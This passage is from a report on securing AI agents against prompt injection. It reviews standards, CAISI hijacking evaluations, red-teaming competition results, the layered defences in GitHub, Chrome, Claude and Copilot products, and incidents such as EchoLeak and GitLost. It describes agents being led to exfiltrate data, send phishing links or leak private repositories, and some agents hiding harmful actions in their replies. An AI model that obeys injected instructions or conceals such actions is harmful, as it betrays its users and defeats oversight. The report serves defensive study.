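| Assess security risks from new or changed settings | Shall |
| Log system and user actions | Shall |
| Analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches | Should |
| Keep a log of changes to system prompts | Should |
| Use independent security testers | Should |
| Treat a major update as a new version and test it again | Should |

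An operator could therefore comply while keeping logs that nobody reads, which seems an odd limit for the requirement. The "shall" items bind an organisation only if it claims to meet the standard or if something else, such as a contract, requires it to. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation as its basis. Other laws may still apply to the operator, including data protection law, which ETSI mentions.

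NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, MeriTalk reported that NIST was asking companies how they measure and improve the security of their agents. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices define a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's action, which excludes a refund agent hijacked by instructions in a ticket. Their advice on evidence and containment would still be useful in that case.

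### CAISI's hijacking evaluations

CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has repeatedly tested models for agent hijacking since January 2025. The tests took place in simulated workplaces, so they correspond to the part of an audit that covers models, not working pipelines.

The first round showed that attacks work much better when testers design them for a specific model. CAISI's staff also spent several days repairing and extending AgentDojo for that round. They added tasks in which the attacker wanted the agent to run an unfamiliar program, send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or email phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three. An organisation that repeats old tests without maintaining them would miss categories of harm like these.

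The second round compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four US models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on US frontier models. The announcement gives only the ratio, but an operator would also want to know the actual rates, since a ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

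CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a newer private test called HijackEval. The test combined four attacker goals with three places to plant the injected instructions (emails, calendar events and documents). For each combination, CAISI selected the attack that performed best on one set of scenarios, out of 31 public attacks, and then tested it on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer.

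CAISI then ran an automated attacker that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more iterations than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. An auditor who used only public attacks would have given it a perfect score and missed that difference. The adaptive test was small, with one goal, one injection point and five runs per model, so CAISI's cautious wording ("potentially more robust") seems right. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that the developer's API might give different results.

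### Public red-teaming competitions

Red-teaming competitions attract far more attackers than an operator could hire. The company Gray Swan has run the largest with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which covered direct and indirect attacks. Dziemian and colleagues report on its successor, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The 2025 range across models in the table comes from Gray Swan.

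| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March to April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success per attempt, all models | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
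| Range across models | 1.5% to 6.5% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The similar overall rates don't mean that models made no progress between the two, because the scenarios, models and rules all differed.

In the 2025 challenge, indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. These averages are well above the share of all attempts that succeeded, probably because the organisers calculated them differently. The gap between indirect and direct attacks is therefore more informative than the individual rates.

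The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. With a single query, each model broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten queries, the figure was close to 100% for most models.

In most of the Arena's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, and its reply met the conditions for concealment in roughly half of those cases. An auditor who judged the agent only by its replies would have missed these concealed attacks.

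Dziemian and colleagues found successful attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. For every model, participants' successes kept rising roughly in line with their attempts. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so switching to another supplier's model may not remove a weakness.

These rates probably overstate the risk from a stranger who writes to the shop, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger. But they had only one turn, and a real attacker can write again after seeing the reply.

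Gray Swan now repeats the Arena with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, then a three-week bug bounty on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Operators should learn more about complete products from the bounty than from tests of models in simulated scenarios.

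Replaying old attacks is a poor substitute for designing new ones. The attacks Dziemian and colleagues collected succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that improvement is probably real, but Gemini 3 Pro was not included when the attacks were collected, so none had been designed for it.

### After a clean audit

Suppose an auditor makes 300 independent attempts to hijack the shop's agent and all of them fail. The highest success rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that satisfies

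(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 1%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. The clean result therefore does not even rule out an agent that would probably fail at least once in 100 hostile tickets. To bring the limit down to 0.01%, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean attempts. Even then, the limit would apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

Agents may also change their behaviour when they are being evaluated, as ASD's ACSC and its partners warn. Obvious test names and empty order histories would make that more likely, so the shop should base its test tickets on real ones, with the personal details replaced.

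API checks can give more definite results because ordinary software applies the same rule each time. If the payment endpoint correctly rejects a request involving another customer's order, it will reject the same request tomorrow unless somebody changes the software or the permissions. But auditors can only test endpoints they know about, and these tests don't show whether the shop's refund policy is too generous.

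There is no good evidence yet on whether regular audits reduce incidents. Neither the six agencies nor ETSI cites a study showing that they do, and RAND's tables give a reason for each control but no measured effect. The CAISI evaluations and the competitions show only that testers find weaknesses when they look for them.

A good study of whether audits reduce incidents would start audits at randomly chosen times across many similar operators and have outsiders count incidents the same way at each. Comparing operators that audit with those that don't would be misleading, because careful organisations probably audit more and have fewer incidents anyway, while organisations that audit also find incidents that others miss.

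## Combined defences in deployed products

GitHub, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have published accounts of how they defend their agent products against injection. All four combine controls on what the model reads with controls on what it can do. Only Anthropic's accounts include attack success rates with the safeguards on and off.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub hosts code repositories, and its Actions service runs programs automatically when something happens in one, such as someone posting a bug report (an "issue"). With Agentic Workflows, an agent can do some of these jobs. Anyone can post an issue on most public repositories, so the agent is in much the same position as the shop's agent.

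GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains why an agent needs more protection than ordinary software here. By default, everything in an Action shares one trust domain, so a hijacked agent could read any credential on the machine. GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives the controls in roughly this order:

1. Before any request arrives, a compiler checks the workflow's configuration, refuses to give the agent write permissions, and fixes the exact version of each third-party component.
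2. When an event triggers the workflow, software checks the role of the person responsible.
3. A sanitiser normalises the text of the issue or comment, disables HTML tags and removes links to untrusted domains.
4. A gateway filters what the agent's tools return, according to who wrote it. On public repositories, the default is to keep only content from owners, members and collaborators.
5. The agent runs in an isolated container with read-only access. A firewall limits which sites it can contact, and separate containers hold the credentials for its model and tools.
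6. The agent can only propose changes. Software stores the proposals and masks any known credentials in them.
7. A second model, which has no write access, checks the proposals for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
8. Fixed rules limit the type and number of changes, for example to three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run. A separate job then makes the changes that remain.

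The firewall, the gateway and the proxy that carries model requests all keep logs.

The read-only access and the limits on changes apply whatever the agent's model writes. The second model is a weaker control because by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, with a different prompt, so an injection that gets past one may well get past the other. Credential masking looks for exact matches, so it wouldn't catch a page of private source code.

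The author filter is probably the strongest protection against strangers, but it also prevents much of what a public project might want an agent to do. A maintainer who wants the agent to search through strangers' bug reports has to lower the threshold or have trusted reviewers approve each report. GitHub gives no attack success rates for the system or any of its parts.

### Browser agents from Google and Anthropic

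A browser agent reads pages written by strangers, often while the user is logged in to other sites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for Gemini in Chrome.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a kettle. A gating function decides which origins (roughly, websites) are relevant to the task, and which of those the agent may act on as well as read. An advert embedded from an unrelated origin never reaches the model, Gemini. The model then reads the shop's page, with spotlighting and training on known attacks to help it resist injections. A classifier checks the page at the same time and can block actions that result from an injection.

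When Gemini proposes an action, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether it serves the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the action but not the page, so text on the page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects the action, Gemini has to make a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. When Gemini writes a web address itself, ordinary software allows only known public addresses, because an address can carry private data. The agent should ask the user before it makes a purchase, and it also needs confirmation to open banking or medical sites or to sign in with a saved password.

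The critic does much the same job as Task Shield and probably has the same weakness. It may approve an action that serves the user's stated goal but has the wrong details, such as buying the requested kettle from a fraudulent seller.

Google's first release was simpler than this design because it tracked only the origins on which the agent could act. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports a theft of data across websites in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The preconditions for the same attack existed in Chrome with Gemini and in Claude for Chrome, if an injection succeeded. The paper reports no success rates for injections, so it is unclear how often they would succeed.

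*Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a similar set of controls for Anthropic's browser agent. A blocklist and the user's permissions limit which sites the agent can open. One classifier checks incoming content and another checks each action before it runs, a combination Anthropic calls auto mode. The model is also trained to resist injections, and the user must confirm some risky actions, such as downloading a file.

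The table gives attack success rates per attempt as the product developed. Only two pairs of rows share a test: the two Opus rows with 129 scenarios, and the two Fable rows. Other figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model and test | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| First preview, 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, adaptive attacker | 8.0% | 7.6% with the original safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones |
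| Claude Opus 4.8, 129 scenarios | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5, 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5, 110 scenarios | 6.0% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 110 scenarios | 2.6% | 0% |

Willison, who quotes the preview's figures, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". In Anthropic's Opus 4.5 results, the original safeguards added little to a model that already resisted most attacks. Improving the classifiers and the response to detected attacks helped much more. The next two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and the last two from its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. All four rows give results for auto mode.

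The results with auto mode are excellent, but the attacks weren't designed to beat it. In the 110-scenario test, red teamers developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to the newer models. This makes it closer to a static test of auto mode than an adaptive one. The tests also didn't measure how much legitimate work the safeguards block.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

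Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions and drafts text using an employee's emails, files and chats. A hostile email from an outsider would meet these controls:

1. An email filter looks for injections. According to a notice from Microsoft, it treats them as phishing and quarantines them automatically, and it is on by default for eligible customers.
2. If the email gets through, Copilot can retrieve it when the employee asks a question. Copilot can open only what that employee can open, and administrators can label files to restrict its use of them further.
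3. Classifiers check for injections. Nakibly (2025), writing for Microsoft, says that Copilot then blocks a malicious prompt or ignores the instructions in the retrieved text.
4. System instructions and Spotlighting encourage the model to treat the email as data.
5. Software blocks known ways for an answer to send data out, including certain untrusted links.
6. The employee has to start or approve privileged actions. Copilot can draft an email, for example, but the employee has to send it.

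Copilot also keeps audit logs for up to 180 days on the standard plan and a year on the premium one, with an option to extend this to ten years.

Microsoft says it doesn't rely on blocking every injection and prefers deterministic controls where it can use them. This is sensible, but one of those controls, limiting an attacker to the data that the employee can access, is less reassuring than it sounds. For many employees, that data includes years of email and a lot of shared files, which is presumably what the attacker wants. Under the rule that David C passed on, Copilot's privileges would instead drop to the outsider's level when it read the outsider's email.

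Microsoft's accounts of these layers include no success rates with and without them, so an outsider can't tell how much each one contributes.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the shop has a sanitiser, a detector and a trained model, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. In general, the share is

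m₁ × m₂|₁ × m₃|₁₂

where m₁ is the first layer's miss rate, m₂|₁ is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that passed the first, and m₃|₁₂ is the third layer's miss rate on attacks that passed both. Testing each layer separately gives only the overall miss rates, not the ones this formula needs.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss lets many more attacks through. Suppose 1% of attacks beat all three layers because of a weakness the layers share, and the layers miss the remaining attacks independently. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but about 1.1% of attacks now get through, about 11 times as many as if the layers were fully independent. If the shared weakness covers 5% of attacks, about 5% get through.

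An adaptive attacker will look for those attacks and send only them. This may be why pairing Meta SecAlign with other defences added so little protection in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

Layers are more likely to share a weakness if they all use language models to read the same text. A refund cap doesn't depend on the ticket's text, so wording that gets past the detector can't also get past the cap. The shop would therefore probably gain more from adding a cap than a second detector.

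False alarms also add up across layers. If three layers each independently block 1% of customers' harmless tickets, together they block about 3%.

### Tests with layers switched off

Wen and colleagues' results for AgentSys allow a rough check of independence. Isolation alone cut attack success from 30.7% to 2.2%, and the checking model and sanitiser alone cut it to 8.6%. If the two sets of controls missed attacks independently, the rate with everything on would be

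30.7% × (2.2 / 30.7) × (8.6 / 30.7) ≈ 0.6%

The measured rate was 0.8%, which is fairly close. One would hope for this result, because isolation and checking work in very different ways. However, the attacks were static.

Anthropic's results are less encouraging. In both system cards, Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions "independently". The two safeguards act at different points, but they may still miss the same attacks. The browser tests can't show whether they do, because they only compare using both safeguards with using neither.

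The Fable 5.1 card has a better test for this purpose, in which Anthropic changed only whether the probes were on. The attacker was an automated system from Gray Swan, trained on 40 coding scenarios and then given 200 attempts at each one. The fourth column is the rate with probes divided by the rate without them.

| Agent's model | Attack success, no probes | Attack success, with probes | Share of the original rate that remained | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
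|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, with thinking | 90.9% | 18.2% | 20% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 23% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with thinking | 19.5% | 15.8% | 81% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without thinking | 40.3% | 37.5% | 93% | 40 of 40 |

The probes eliminated four-fifths of the successful attacks against Opus 5 but very few of those against Sonnet 5. If the probes missed attacks independently of the model, the fourth column would be about the same in every row. Perhaps the attacks that fool Sonnet 5 are mostly ones that the probes also miss, or perhaps the probes work differently on each model; the totals don't show which. In either case, multiplying the probes' average miss rate by the model's would have given the wrong combined miss rate.

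The last column matters most when the attacker is persistent. With Opus 5, the probes cut the attacker's success rate per attempt by 80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions because the attacker trained on the same scenarios, and a real attacker would risk detection after many attempts.

One safeguard can also weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier against misuse for hacking, which passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the coding test without probes, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the requests the classifier passed on may have contained the stronger attacks. On Gray Swan's separate benchmark, the fallback to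 Opus 4.8 made no noticeable difference. Still, an operator who tested Fable 5.1 without the fallback would have missed all the successful attacks in the coding test.

### EchoLeak and the next Copilot leak

EchoLeak, the exploit that used an outsider's email to make Copilot leak an employee's data, is the best-known injection flaw in a deployed product. The security group Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. There was no evidence that attackers had used it.

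Copilot lacked a control separating the outsider's email from the employee's private data. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers argue that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Copilot's permission model didn't prevent the leak because the employee was allowed to see all the leaked data.

Attackers could also extract data through Copilot's output. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, notes that a dozen products had already had similar flaws. Each combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. An operator can prevent such theft by removing any one of the three. For an email assistant, the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove, since the assistant is useless without access to the email.

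Microsoft said in July 2025, a month after the EchoLeak disclosure, that it generally responds to reports of such leaks by blocking the route the data took and then looking for variants. The original fix may well have held against EchoLeak itself, but this approach doesn't seem to have closed every route. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in June 2026, in which Copilot again put a user's data into outgoing requests, this time after the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw on its servers too, and again there were no reports of real attacks.

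### Agents in GitHub Actions

In late 2025, the security company Aikido found a common mistake in how companies had connected coding agents to GitHub Actions, and named it PromptPwnd. According to HEAL Security's *Prompt Injection Flaw in GitHub Actions Hits Fortune 500 Firms*, the companies put outsiders' text into the prompts of agents that could run privileged commands. Aikido confirmed the problem in at least five Fortune 500 companies. It affected workflows that used Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

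The workflows did not apply least privilege. They combined untrusted text with privileges, so changing the agent's model would not have removed the flaw. Aikido released scanning rules to help companies find this pattern in their own workflows. Whether the fix lasted depends on each company, and there is no central record of the results.

Some flaws were in the suppliers' own software. GMO Flatt Security reports that it found vulnerabilities in Claude Code GitHub Actions, which Anthropic had fixed as of version 1.0.94. Pinning a workflow to a specific version is otherwise good protection against a supplier's unwelcome changes, but a company that had pinned an older version would have to update it to get the fix.

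GitHub's Agentic Workflows address the PromptPwnd pattern by giving the agent no credentials and no direct write access. But in July 2026, researchers at Noma Security disclosed a flaw, which they called GitLost, in the new product. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that an outsider without an account's credentials could get data from private repositories by posting one issue in a public repository.

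Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. The design had many layers, but the broad permissions effectively removed an important one and left the design too dependent on that guardrail. GitHub had announced in March that it planned further controls based on whether a repository was public or private, which is the boundary that GitLost crossed. Maintainers can reduce the risk themselves by preventing workflows that read strangers' issues from also reading private repositories.

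### Injection attempts on the public web

Researchers disclosed all of these flaws, so they show that attacks were possible but not that anyone was carrying them out. According to SecurityWeek, Google looked for actual attempts by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection patterns, then using Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives.

Google found that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages contained instructions to delete all files on the user's machine, though Google thought these were unlikely to work. Most of the injections seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, with none of the advanced methods from recent research.

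The archive adds two to three billion pages a month, so the search was very broad. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the search focused on static websites, including blogs, forums and comment sections, and left out social media. It also couldn't cover emails, support tickets or shared documents, where an attacker with a specific target would probably put an injection.

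Searching for known patterns is also more likely to find amateur attacks, because skilled attackers have good reason to avoid familiar wording. The lack of advanced attacks in the results is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. The 32% is a relative increase over three months, which could come from a small number of new pages. The archive doesn't record whether any agent read the pages or followed the planted instructions, so the instructions are evidence only of attempted attacks.

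Microsoft has found companies putting prompts into links to influence which sources AI assistants remember and recommend. The companies seem to be treating this as a new form of search optimisation. This makes it more likely that ordinary business content will occasionally contain an injection, and a detector would be correct to flag it even if nobody was trying to steal anything.

None of these figures gives the chance that the shop's next ticket is hostile. The shop could estimate this much better from a month of its own logs, with a clerk checking a random sample of tickets as well as those the detector flagged.
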